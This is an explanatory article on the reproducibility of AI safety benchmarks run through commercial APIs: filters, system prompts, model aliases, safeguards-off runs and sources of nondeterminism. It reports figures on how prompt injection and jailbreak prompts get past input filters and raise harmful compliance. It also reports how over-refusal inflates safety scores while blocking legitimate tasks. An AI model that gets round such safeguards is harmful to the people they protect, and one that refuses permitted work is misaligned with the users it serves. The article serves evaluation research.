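# Reproducibility of AI safety benchmarks run through public production APIs

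## What happens to a request sent to a public AI endpoint

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how an AI system responds to requests it should refuse, and sometimes to harmless requests that look dangerous. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sell access to their language models (GPT, Claude and Grok, respectively) through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends text to an internet address, called the public endpoint, and receives text in return. Researchers can run a safety benchmark through this endpoint with an ordinary paid account, and anyone else with an account can then try to repeat the test. But the company can change the system behind the endpoint at any time, and may not notify customers.

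A safety benchmark run through a public API tests both the model and the company's software around it, although people usually say it measures "the model". In the strict sense, a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are produced by training and determine which words are likely to follow a given text. Every request also passes through the company's software, which checks the account, adds its own instructions, screens the prompt and the answer, and decides which machine does the work.

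### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark has a prompt set, sampled answers, a grader and a score. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) contains a typical example. The prompt set holds several thousand requests, in six languages, that violate xAI's safety policy. Grok 4.1 answers them, and a separate model, the grader, classifies each answer as help or a refusal. The score is the share of prompts on which Grok helped, which was 7% for the version that reasons before responding and 5% for the version that responds at once.

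xAI labels this number an "answer rate" in one card and "compliance" in another. Harmful-compliance rate is a clearer term for it: the share of prompts that should meet a refusal on which the system gives the disallowed help. Its counterpart is the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the system refuses. A benchmark needs both, since a system that refused everything would have a perfect harmful-compliance rate and no use.

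Each answer is a random sample. The language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the serving software draws one fragment according to those probabilities. This repeats until the answer is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal in one run and the requested instructions in the next.

### The route of one harmful prompt

A prompt from such a set might ask for help breaking into a company's computer network. The route it follows, described below, combines what several providers document, and any one service may merge, reorder or omit steps.

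Each request carries a key that identifies the tester's account, and the first check concerns the account as much as the prompt. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error instead of an answer and emails a warning. For suspicious cybersecurity traffic, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to certain models and return the error code `cyber_policy`. The ban can cover the whole organisation, or a single user if the customer attaches an identifier to each of its users. A few thousand harmful test prompts look much like the traffic these checks are meant to stop. The tester chooses the account and the identifiers and can see the errors, but OpenAI sets the thresholds and warns that its criteria may change with real-world usage or new releases. In ChatGPT and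 the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may also temporarily run extra checks on every request from an account with a risky recent history, so prompts late in a long run can face stricter checks than earlier ones.

Next, the service turns the model name in the request into a specific set of weights. Some names are snapshots, which are dated or numbered versions that the provider promises not to change. Others are aliases, which the provider may point to a newer version at any time. The form of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. At xAI, a bare model name leads to the latest stable version, a name ending in `-latest` leads to the newest, and only a name with a date refers to a fixed release. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, however, the undated name `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, while the older `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated version.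 OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to the model behind the name `chat-latest` on 6 August and 7 October 2026, so a tester who used that name in September and repeats the run in late October will have tested two models under the same name. For OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, the list of snapshots and aliases in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* contains only the undated `gpt-6-astra`.

Choosing a snapshot fixes the model's weights but not the software around them. Anthropic states that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can all change, and that such updates occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior". It gives no measurements of these differences. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and on 25 September it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' handling of pictures, without changing the models' names. It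 advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Text-only benchmarks were presumably unaffected, but a tester would need to read the changelog to know about the fix.

The provider adds text that the tester did not write. A system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and steers the model's answers. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) discloses that the company deploys the model in its API with a fixed system prompt prefix that reminds the model of xAI's safety policy. Testers can supply their own system message, which xAI's software appends after the prefix, but they cannot control the prefix. The card describes the prefix's purpose but does not include its text, and testers have no direct way to tell if xAI changes it.

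xAI was unusually explicit about how far this prefix reached. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), on a model for programming, the company states that all its evaluations and all production deployments insert the prefix. It also trained the model to rank the safety policy above any other system instructions, and those above the user's messages. The reported harmful-compliance rate of 0.00 on ordinary chat prompts is therefore a result for the weights and the prefix together. xAI did not publish the rate without it, although it says that the policy text enables the model to refuse "far more harmful requests". These two cards date from August and September 2025.

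An input filter may stop the prompt before the model responds. The filter is usually a smaller model that only sorts prompts into permitted and forbidden. Grok 4 Fast's filters reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material, so the network break-in request in this example might well reach the model, while a question about nerve agents would not. xAI tested Grok 4.1's filter separately from the model and found that it let through 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20% when the tester added a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a system's instructions. For chemistry, the figures were 0% and 12%.

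Providers report hard blocks, which are refusals that come from a filter and not from the model, in different ways. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, returns an error that names the category of content, and it lets customers configure the filters. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic returns a normal response instead of an error, with the stop reason "refusal" and a category field for the policy area. The model's own refusals can carry the same stop reason, and Anthropic directs developers to the category field to learn which classifier blocked the request. If a test script saves only the text of each answer, the tester loses this information and can't decide later how to count such blocks.

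When a service blocks a request, it may send it to a different and usually weaker model, which is called a fallback. Anthropic's API does this only if the developer turns the option on. If the classifiers of Claude Fable 5 then block a request, the API retries it with Claude Opus 4.8 and notes this in the response. Inspect, the open-source testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can request the fallback and records which model produced each answer. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, however, the option has no effect when the tester reaches Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. xAI promises in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models".

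The route a request takes depends on the access path, which is the particular way a tester reaches a model with a given type of account. For Grok 4.6, xAI lists its own API, a terminal-based coding agent, the code editor Cursor, add-ins for Microsoft Office, and gateways such as OpenRouter that pass requests on to many providers. xAI adds runtime filters only "on some deployment surfaces" and does not specify which.

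If the prompt reaches the model, the model generates an answer on hardware that serves many customers at once, and small numerical differences in processing can change the text even when every setting is the same. Testers have been able to adjust the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and request log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each fragment of text. Both options are becoming less common. GPT-6 Astra supports neither, as OpenAI announced at its release. xAI ignores requests for log probabilities on Grok 4.20 and newer models without returning an error, so a script that requests them still runs but records none.

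A tester using xAI's API can still monitor a short code, called a fingerprint, in each response. xAI's *Fingerprint* explains that the code changes whenever model parameters, server settings or the underlying infrastructure change. A new fingerprint in the middle of a run is good reason to treat the results from before and after it separately, but it does not show which component changed or whether the change affects safety.

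An output filter then checks the answer, either once it is finished or while it is still being generated. Microsoft applies its content filters to answers as well as prompts. Anthropic can block a request after Claude has started to respond, which leaves the tester with a fragment. Requests can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Since September 2026, OpenAI has used separate error codes for a customer whose traffic rises too fast and for a model that is temporarily overloaded. A sizeable benchmark run will probably collect a mixture of complete answers, fragments, blocks and technical errors.

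Everything the endpoint returns goes to the grader, the only step the tester controls. The tester has less control if the grader is also a commercial model behind a public endpoint. Its provider then resolves the model name to a version, applies filters and makes changes that the tester can't see, and a filter may block the answers that most need grading.

### How the parts affect each other

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Neumann and Singh argue that testers cannot rely on measuring each component once and multiplying the results. They describe a layer of mechanisms between the company that trains a model and the developer whose application uses it: system prompts, guardrails, moderation, memory, tools, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision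 to save computing power. They claim that these components can amplify, dampen or cancel one another's effects, and that each party typically sees and controls only the components it manages. A test of the whole application can therefore show that something happened without showing why.

The paper is a conceptual argument and contains no experiment, but a little arithmetic supports it. For a system with filters on both sides of the model,

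harmful-compliance rate = (share of harmful prompts that pass the input filter) × (share of *those* that the model helps with) × (share of *those* answers that pass the output filter).

The second factor is hard to estimate from separate tests of the filter and the model. Suppose the input filter passes 3% of harmful prompts and the model, tested alone, helps with 7%. If the two were independent, about 0.2% of harmful prompts would pass the filter and get the model's help, before any output filtering. But the prompts that pass the filter are likely to be the well-disguised ones, which are also the most likely to get the model's help. If the model helps with half of them, the rate is 1.5%, about seven times as high.

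xAI's figures for Grok 4 Fast include a measured interaction, in this case for honesty. On a test of whether the model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, xAI found a dishonesty rate of 0.47 with reasoning switched on and 0.63 with it off. Adding an instruction to be truthful to the system prompt cut the first figure to 0.21 and the second only to 0.54. The same few words, with the same weights behind them, were worth 26 percentage points in one configuration and 9 in the other.

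### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

Repeatability is agreement between runs by the same tester with the same setup over a short time. Reproducibility means that another tester, or the same one at a later date, can follow the published method and get a matching result. A benchmark can be highly repeatable one day and impossible to reproduce a month later because a model alias points to a different version or a filter has changed. Validity is a separate property: whether the score measures what its publisher claims.

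An error at xAI illustrates how a score can be repeatable without being valid. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI realised that its earlier model cards had reported refusal results for the English prompts only, although the prompt set covered six languages. Anyone at the company who reran the faulty setup would presumably have got much the same number, but it was not a valid measure of refusals in all six languages. Outsiders could not have reproduced the result because the prompt set is internal.

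Sometimes the published figure itself changes. xAI released its Grok 4.6 model card on 12 August 2026 and five days later corrected the results of four evaluations, including those for self-harm and honesty. A tester who failed to match the original numbers during those five days could not have known whether the fault lay in the test, the system or the card.

In other cases the provider retires the model. *xAI models*, an independent tracker of model releases, lists Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 as retired. If the tracker is right, customers can no longer check the near-zero harmful-compliance rates that xAI reported for these models, even with a careful record of the method.

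## What a test of the whole system measures, and what it hides

A company can release a new version that scores better at the public endpoint even though the underlying model is worse, because the filters around the model can hide the change. There are still good arguments for testing the whole system, as well as for testing the model with its filters switched off.

### The formula and a worked example

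With a letter for each rate, the multiplication in the previous section becomes

S = (1 − b) × v × (1 − d)

Here S is the harmful-compliance rate of the whole system, and b is the share of harmful prompts that the input filter blocks. v is the share of unblocked prompts to which the model gives a harmful answer, and d is the share of those answers that the output filter stops.

Suppose a company replaces version A of its system with version B, and a tester sends the same 1,000 harmful prompts to each.

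| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Rates | b = 0.5, v = 0.1, d = 0.5 | b = 0.8, v = 0.2, d = 0.5 |
| Prompts blocked at input | 500 | 800 |
| Prompts that reach the model | 500 | 200 |
| Harmful answers from the model | 50 | 40 |
| Harmful answers stopped at output | 25 | 20 |
| Harmful answers delivered | 25 | 20 |
| System score S | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The system score improves by a fifth while the model's own rate of harmful answers doubles, from 10% to 20%. A tester who published only S would report that version B is safer, which would be true for people who send these prompts to this endpoint. But if both filters failed, and the models' rates held for the whole prompt set, version B would deliver 200 harmful answers and version A would deliver 100.

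### Why v and d have to be conditional

The prompts that get past an input filter may be the ones the model is most likely to help with, so the rate v can double without any change to the weights.

Suppose that 200 of the 500 prompts that reach version A's model are well disguised and 300 are plain. The model helps with 40 of the disguised prompts and 10 of the plain ones, 50 in all. The company then keeps the model but installs a stricter filter that also blocks the 300 plain prompts. The model now receives only the 200 disguised prompts and still helps with 40 of them, so v rises to 20%. These are exactly the figures for version B. Even an outsider who knew b, v and d for both versions could not tell whether the model had become worse or the filter had become stricter. To find out, someone would have to do a safeguards-off run, sending the full prompt set to each model with the filters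 around it disabled. Normally only the developer and evaluators it chooses can do this.

The same reasoning applies to d, the output filter's success rate on the answers this model writes to the prompts that reach the model. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful texts in a standard collection might catch a different share of these answers, which may be shorter, vaguer or more technical.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports the counts needed to calculate all three rates. The researchers placed Jev, a filter that estimates the probability that a text is harmful, around Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Jev blocked prompts that it scored at 0.9 or above and let through those below 0.3. For prompts in between, it also checked the model's answer. The researchers used 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a test set that contrasts dangerous questions with harmless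 ones that sound similar. Jev blocked 151 of them at input (b = 75.5%). The model answered 42 of the remaining 49 (v = 86%), and Jev stopped 5 of those answers (d = 12%). The other 37 answers reached the user (S = 18.5%).

With no filter, the model answered 178 of the 200 prompts, or 89%. With a stricter input filter that blocked everything scored at 0.5 or above, 19 prompts got through and the model answered 15 of them, or 79%. The value of v was therefore 89%, 86% or 79% depending on the filter. The model cannot have caused the difference, because the researchers generated one answer per prompt and reused it in every configuration. Unlike in the invented example, v fell as the filter became stricter, although 19 prompts are too few to establish a trend. Using the unfiltered 89% in the formula for the tiered setup would have predicted a system rate of 19.2% instead of 18.5%. That error is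 small, but it could be larger for another filter and model.

The denominator matters for d too. Jev checked only 33 of the 42 answers, because the other nine were responses to low-scoring prompts. It stopped 15% of the answers it checked, which is 12% of all the answers, and the formula needs the 12%.

These counts slightly overstate harmful compliance. Cognetti and Krishnamachari treated a response as an answer unless it was empty or contained one of 14 refusal phrases. When one of them read 40 of the unfiltered model's supposed answers to harmful prompts, 34 were harmful and six were safe.

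### The case for testing through the public endpoint

Users and most attackers get their answers from the whole system. Earlier studies of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, tended to test the model alone. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that these studies may have overstated how often jailbreaks succeed in practice.

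The rules of AILuminate, one of the larger safety benchmarks, reflect this view. The benchmark, from the nonprofit MLCommons, tests chatbots on 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice, and grades each chatbot from Poor to Excellent. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0, states that readers should interpret the results "strictly as system-level risk and reliability measurements".

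According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Mistral Large and Ministral 8B, two models from 2024, each earned a Fair when MLCommons tested them through the API. A Fair means more than 1.5 times as many violations as a reference system composited from two small open models. When MLCommons added output moderation, both rose to Good, which means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many. In the formula, d went up and, judging by the labels, nothing else changed. A business that saw the Good and then bought plain API access would have got the system graded Fair.

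Another advantage is that outsiders can repeat the test without the provider's permission. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) used the official APIs of five providers to test whether their systems would disclose dangerous biomedical information. It presented 24 scenarios, such as bypassing a laboratory's containment rules, in 20 ways each (for example, as a thesis chapter or a declassified archive), for a total of 480 prompts. Its main measure was the share of responses that contained specific technical details, with or without a complete procedure. This share ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 64.0% for Qwen 3.7 Max.

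Zhu and colleagues define the deployed system as the model together with its hidden instructions, classifiers and filters, much as AILuminate's designers do. They call their results a "timestamped evaluation" of the versions available when they collected the data. To reproduce those results, a tester would need the same API identifier, settings, collection period and provider-side behaviour, and nobody can return to the original dates. Testers may also be unable to get all the prompts, because Zhu and colleagues require users to accept terms of responsible use and may redact sensitive prompts, and some of AILuminate's prompts are hidden.

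System-level tests also catch faults in the filters, which a run with safeguards off would miss. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment, the unfiltered model refused three of 250 harmless XSTest questions, an over-refusal rate of 1.2%. With the strict input filter in place, users got no answer to 27 of the questions (10.8%), and the filter accounted for 24 of those refusals. The output check in the tiered setup blocked 13 answers, of which seven were harmful and six were safe.

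A system-level test finds such faults only if it includes harmless requests. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gives AI agents office tasks such as approving a payment, and pairs each suspicious task with a legitimate version in which the requester has permission. When the provider's filter blocks the agent, a suspicious run counts as safe unless the harm has already happened, and a legitimate run counts as a failure. A filter that blocked everything would therefore score 100% for safety and 0% for completed work. Safety scores alone would have put GPT-6 Astra slightly ahead of Gemini 4, since it avoided harm in 99.1% of the suspicious runs compared with 98.2%, but Astra completed only 84.2% of the legitimate runs, compared with 94.2% for Gemini 4.

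The last argument concerns which endpoint to test. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers a model available both in the Meta AI assistant and through an API for developers. Meta concentrated on the API and treated it as a "conservative upper bound" on the additional risk across all its products. Meta reasoned that the API gives users the most freedom, since developers can write their own instructions to the model, connect it to tools and build agents around it. An attacker with these options should be able to do at least as much damage as one limited to the assistant.

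Meta's own results support part of this. On 80 requests for help with cyberattacks, the system with its safeguards never complied when the tester simply asked. When the tester added developer instructions that Meta had optimised for jailbreaks, the system complied with 2.8%. Meta describes the developer prompt as a route of attack that opened with the API, not with the assistant's launch. But the argument also assumes that the assistant's filters are at least as strong as the API's, and that the assistant has no features of its own that an attacker could exploit. If either assumption fails, the API result is no longer an upper bound.

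### What the filters hide

If b is 1, then S is zero whatever the model would have done. Naphade (2026) reports this case in *AIR-BENCH Live*. The benchmark contains harmful prompts in four languages and scores responses from 0, for full compliance, to 1, for refusal. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each scored 1.00, which Naphade attributes entirely to API moderation that blocked every prompt before the model ran. Naphade scored the 12 other models on their own behaviour, and their scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The two perfect scores don't measure how either model behaves or show which of the two is safer. Naphade did not measure how many harmless requests the same moderation would block.

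A block rate of 100% is also suspiciously high, because some of the prompts concerned matters as mild as academic dishonesty. When Meta sent harmful biology prompts to the same two models through their APIs, GPT-5.5 refused only 69.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94.9%. Naphade's account may have triggered restrictions of the kind OpenAI describes for organisations that repeatedly send risky requests. If so, the perfect scores partly reflect the account's history.

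Refusals can also prevent a tester from measuring what a model can do. When Meta compared Muse Spark 1.1 with its rivals on knowledge of biology and chemistry that could help with weapons, it left out Claude Opus 4.8 because that model refused too many of the questions. For its own model, Meta used a "helpful-only" variant that had never been trained to refuse, and outsiders have no such variant of Claude. A tester using the public endpoint may be unable to tell a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that has it behind a good filter.

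The causes of a difference are just as hard to separate. Zhu and colleagues point out that their five systems differ in architecture, training data, safety training, hidden instructions and moderation, and that their study controlled for none of these, so they decline to conclude from the ranking that any provider or training method is inherently safer. The same problem arises when a tester compares two versions from one company. If S falls from 2.5% to 2.0%, the company may have trained the model better, tightened a filter or rewritten the system prompt, and each would call for a different response from a customer or regulator.

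It matters whether the model or a filter blocked a harmful request, because filters can fail and aren't present everywhere the model is used. An attacker may find a phrasing that the input filter misses. A reseller may offer the same weights with weaker filters, and a thief who copied the weights would have none. Because other companies will build applications on its API with their own safeguards, Meta tested agent misuse without any system-level defences, so any resistance had to come from the model. Those results are more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the model in a new setting than a score from Meta's own filtered endpoint.

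This objection has limits. Few customers will use a commercial model with its filters off, and a system can have a high safeguards-off rate and still be safe in normal use. A company might reasonably train a model to refuse less, to make it more useful to doctors or security researchers, and rely on filters to block harmful uses. The invented version B could be the result of such a decision. Whether that decision was wise depends on how reliable the filters are, which a single measurement of S can't establish.

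### Reporting both kinds of run

A run through the public endpoint estimates how often people currently get harmful help from the service, while a run with the safeguards off estimates how often they would get it without the filters. A developer can publish both results, and the difference between them shows how much of the safety depends on the filters.

Meta did this for several tests of cyber misuse, in which an automated attacker tried to get harmful help either in one message or over a conversation of up to ten turns. Each figure is the share of attacks that succeeded.

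| Test | Model alone | With system safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CyberBench, one message | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| CyberBench, conversation | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| Poly-Guard Bench, one message | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Poly-Guard Bench, conversation | 11.2% | 6.9% |
| RedCode, one message | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| RedCode, conversation | 12.0% | 12.0% |

The safeguards cut successful attacks by almost three quarters on single-message CyberBench, which consists of requests for help with cyberattacks. They made almost no difference on RedCode, which tests whether the model will write or run harmful code. Readers who saw only the right-hand column would not know that Meta's filters had almost no effect on the 12.0% result. The comparison is inexact because the attacker adapted to each target, so the two configurations did not receive identical prompts. It also doesn't separate the effects of input and output filtering.

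Publishing both numbers helps only if the labels are clear, and Meta's are inconsistent. At the start of Meta's report, "Muse Spark 1.1" means the model without system-level guardrails, and "Muse Spark 1.1 System" means the deployed version. In the section on cyber capabilities, "Muse Spark 1.1" means the helpful-only variant. In the summary scorecard, the column headed "Muse Spark 1.1" gives 6.9% for Poly-Guard Bench, which is the result with system safeguards, while other rows in the same column come from tests without them. Anyone who checks that column against the scorecard for Meta's next model could easily compare two different configurations. xAI's model cards also mix the two kinds of run.

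Outsiders can partly separate the model's behavior from the provider's blocking if the provider marks its blocks. Zhu and colleagues observed provider blocks on only one system, GPT-5.6-Sol. The provider blocked 93 of the 480 prompts, so b was 19.4%. The system disclosed technical details in 103 responses, which is 21.5% of all prompts, or 26.6% of the 387 that the provider did not block.

The higher figure is not a safeguards-off rate, because nobody knows what the model would have done with the 93 blocked prompts. If it had refused all 93, its rate on the full set would be 21.5%. If it had given details every time, the rate would be 196 out of 480, or 40.8%. The true figure could be anywhere between these two limits, which assume that no output filter removed any answers and would both be higher if one had. Only OpenAI, or someone it gave access to, could narrow the range.

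### Who gets to test without filters

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded what access each company gave outside evaluators. Its index covers models from 2025, and many entries rely on the companies' own answers to a survey.

OpenAI reported the widest range of access for GPT-5. Its evaluators collectively had the standard API with normal filters, an API with the filters disabled, and a helpful-only or base model with neither filters nor training to refuse. The longest continuous period of access before release was between two and three weeks. Google DeepMind disabled the filters for Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not provide a helpful-only or base model, and gave evaluators between three and five weeks. xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai reported giving evaluators access to a helpful-only or base model. xAI said its longest period of access was more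 than five weeks, but did not name the evaluators.

The index records that Anthropic gave early snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to UK AISI and to Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, but it does not specify which filters were active. It found no mention of external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give qualified external evaluators adequate access. The code's examples include access to the model versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". The requirement does not apply if the company has already shown that the model is comparably safe to another model, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

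Access also comes with conditions on publication. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish independent tests of a released model without its approval, but need approval to publish results from pre-release testing because they work under a confidentiality agreement. Evaluators who test an unfiltered OpenAI model before release therefore need the company's consent to publish their findings, while anyone can publish a score for the filtered public system. xAI may review and redact evaluators' findings before publication. Z.ai requires no approval once the model is released.

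## Controlled experiments on why the same request gives different answers

A harmful-compliance rate can change between two runs even when the provider has changed nothing. To find out why, researchers keep a model's weights fixed, vary one condition and count how many answers or verdicts change. They mostly use models with downloadable weights and run them on their own machines, where they can control conditions that customers of a public API can't see.

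### Temperature

Before the serving software draws the next fragment of text, or token, it divides the model's raw score for each candidate by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely to be chosen. Suppose that at T = 1 a model opens its answer with a refusal 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10%. At T = 0.7 the share of "Sure" falls to about 4%, and at T = 0.3 to less than 0.1%. At temperature zero the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

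Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how much this matters for refusals by sending 876 harmful requests to four open models. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that initialise the random draws). Claude 3.5 Haiku then graded all 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests had answers with different labels across the 20 runs. The table gives the share of requests whose labels differed among the five answers at a single temperature.

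| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Some of these flips are between refusal and partial help, but many benchmarks use only two verdicts, safe and unsafe. Counting partial help as compliance lowered Larsen's average flip rate over all 20 answers from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal lowered the rate to 11.4%. Flip rates also rise with the number of answers per prompt, because each extra answer is another chance to differ. Rates from studies with different numbers of answers per prompt therefore aren't directly comparable.

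The choice of prompts also matters. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, as were 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 on self-harm. A benchmark without copyright questions would probably have looked much more stable on the same models.

Many benchmarks collect one answer per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority verdict of the five answers for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. At the higher temperature, a single-answer test would therefore have given about one prompt in ten a verdict that differed from the majority.

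One answer per prompt is also a poor measure of what a persistent user could obtain. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model received each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, at a temperature of 0.8 and with no jailbreak added. Manual inspection found at least one harmful answer for about 42% of the requests, although plain requests of this kind rarely produced one in a single attempt. If the model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 200 tries on average would therefore have a 39% chance of giving at least one in 100 tries.

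### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical text

In Larsen's experiment, answers to the same prompt varied even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Llama 3.1 8B returned five identical texts for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The total depends on the order of the additions, and a language model computes many long sums for every token.

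*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post from Thinking Machines Lab, argues that a common explanation for the changing order is mostly wrong. That explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) runs many calculations in parallel and they finish unpredictably. But the same GPU multiplying the same data gives exactly the same result each time, and the routines that generate text avoid operations whose order depends on which calculation finishes first.

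The post instead attributes the differences to batching. A server groups requests from many customers and processes each group together. To keep the hardware busy, its software divides the sums differently for small groups than for large ones, which changes the order of the additions. Group size depends on how busy the server is. If the server received the same set of requests again, it would produce the same answers, but a customer controls only one request in the set.

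Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single changed token can alter everything after it. When the researchers replaced the standard routines with ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

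Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference didn't change the meaning. Counting distinct texts also doesn't measure how many would get a different safety verdict. But the batch effect was the cause of the variation, because removing it made all the variation disappear.

The fix slows the server down. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem and describes a deterministic mode for the serving program SGLang. Only whoever runs the server can turn on such a mode, so API customers depend on the provider's settings.

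Hardware and number formats also affect the answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models with greedy decoding on 12 setups that differed in GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and repeated this in three number formats. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps far fewer digits than the 32-bit FP32. With one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of the answers diverged at some point across setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

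Answers diverge where two candidate tokens are almost tied. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead of "know". Reasoning models are especially prone to this because their answers are long and near-ties are common in them.

In the paper, the reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 BF16 setups. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, the standard deviation was about one point.

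Answers can differ even with a fixed random seed. The seed can reproduce the random draws, but if rounding has slightly shifted the probabilities, the same draw can select a different token. Yuan and colleagues also found variation between setups at a temperature of 0.7. For the same reasoning model on AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of average accuracy fell from 1.7 points with 16 runs per setup to 0.4 with 64. With 64 runs, this model's results varied more in FP32 than in BF16, which the researchers attributed to the small number of problems.

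### Effects on refusals at temperature zero

Most changes in an answer's wording do not change its safety verdict. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports repeated runs of a refusal benchmark with greedy decoding and fixed prompts, in which 12% to 58% of the answers were identical but the verdict changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. These verdict changes are less frequent than the 5% to 12% that Larsen found at temperature zero, perhaps because Larsen used three labels and counted any disagreement among five answers.

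Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall score. If 40 of 1,000 prompts change verdict between two runs, 20 each way, the score stays the same, but a tester comparing the runs prompt by prompt would find 20 apparent regressions and 20 apparent improvements in an unchanged model. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the flips nearly cancelled, but the paper's main comparison between harmful and harmless prompts still moved by 0.01 to 0.06 over four to eight repeats per model. A shift near 0.06 could matter if two versions differ by only a few points.

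*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) compared answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions. It found no overall effect on safety, though the test could have missed shifts smaller than about 4.7 percentage points. The few verdicts that did change tended to change towards unsafe answers, and the suspected flips disappeared when the researchers used routines whose results don't depend on batch size. Batching therefore seems able to turn a refusal into compliance, but only rarely, and there is little sign that it can explain a large change in a benchmark score.

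### Variation from the grader

A verdict can also flip because the grader labels the same answer differently when it grades it again. The cleanest way to measure this is to save the answers and regrade them. Larsen did something similar with the prompts for which all five greedy answers were identical. The grader gave conflicting labels to identical answers on one of 643 such prompts for Llama and nine of 154 (5.8%) for Qwen 2.5.

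At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero came from the grader rather than the model. The true number could be much higher, because the grader alone would produce about 51 inconsistent verdicts if the 5.8% rate held for all 876 prompts. Some of this inconsistency was avoidable, because the grader ran at its default temperature of 1.0 while the models under test ran at zero.

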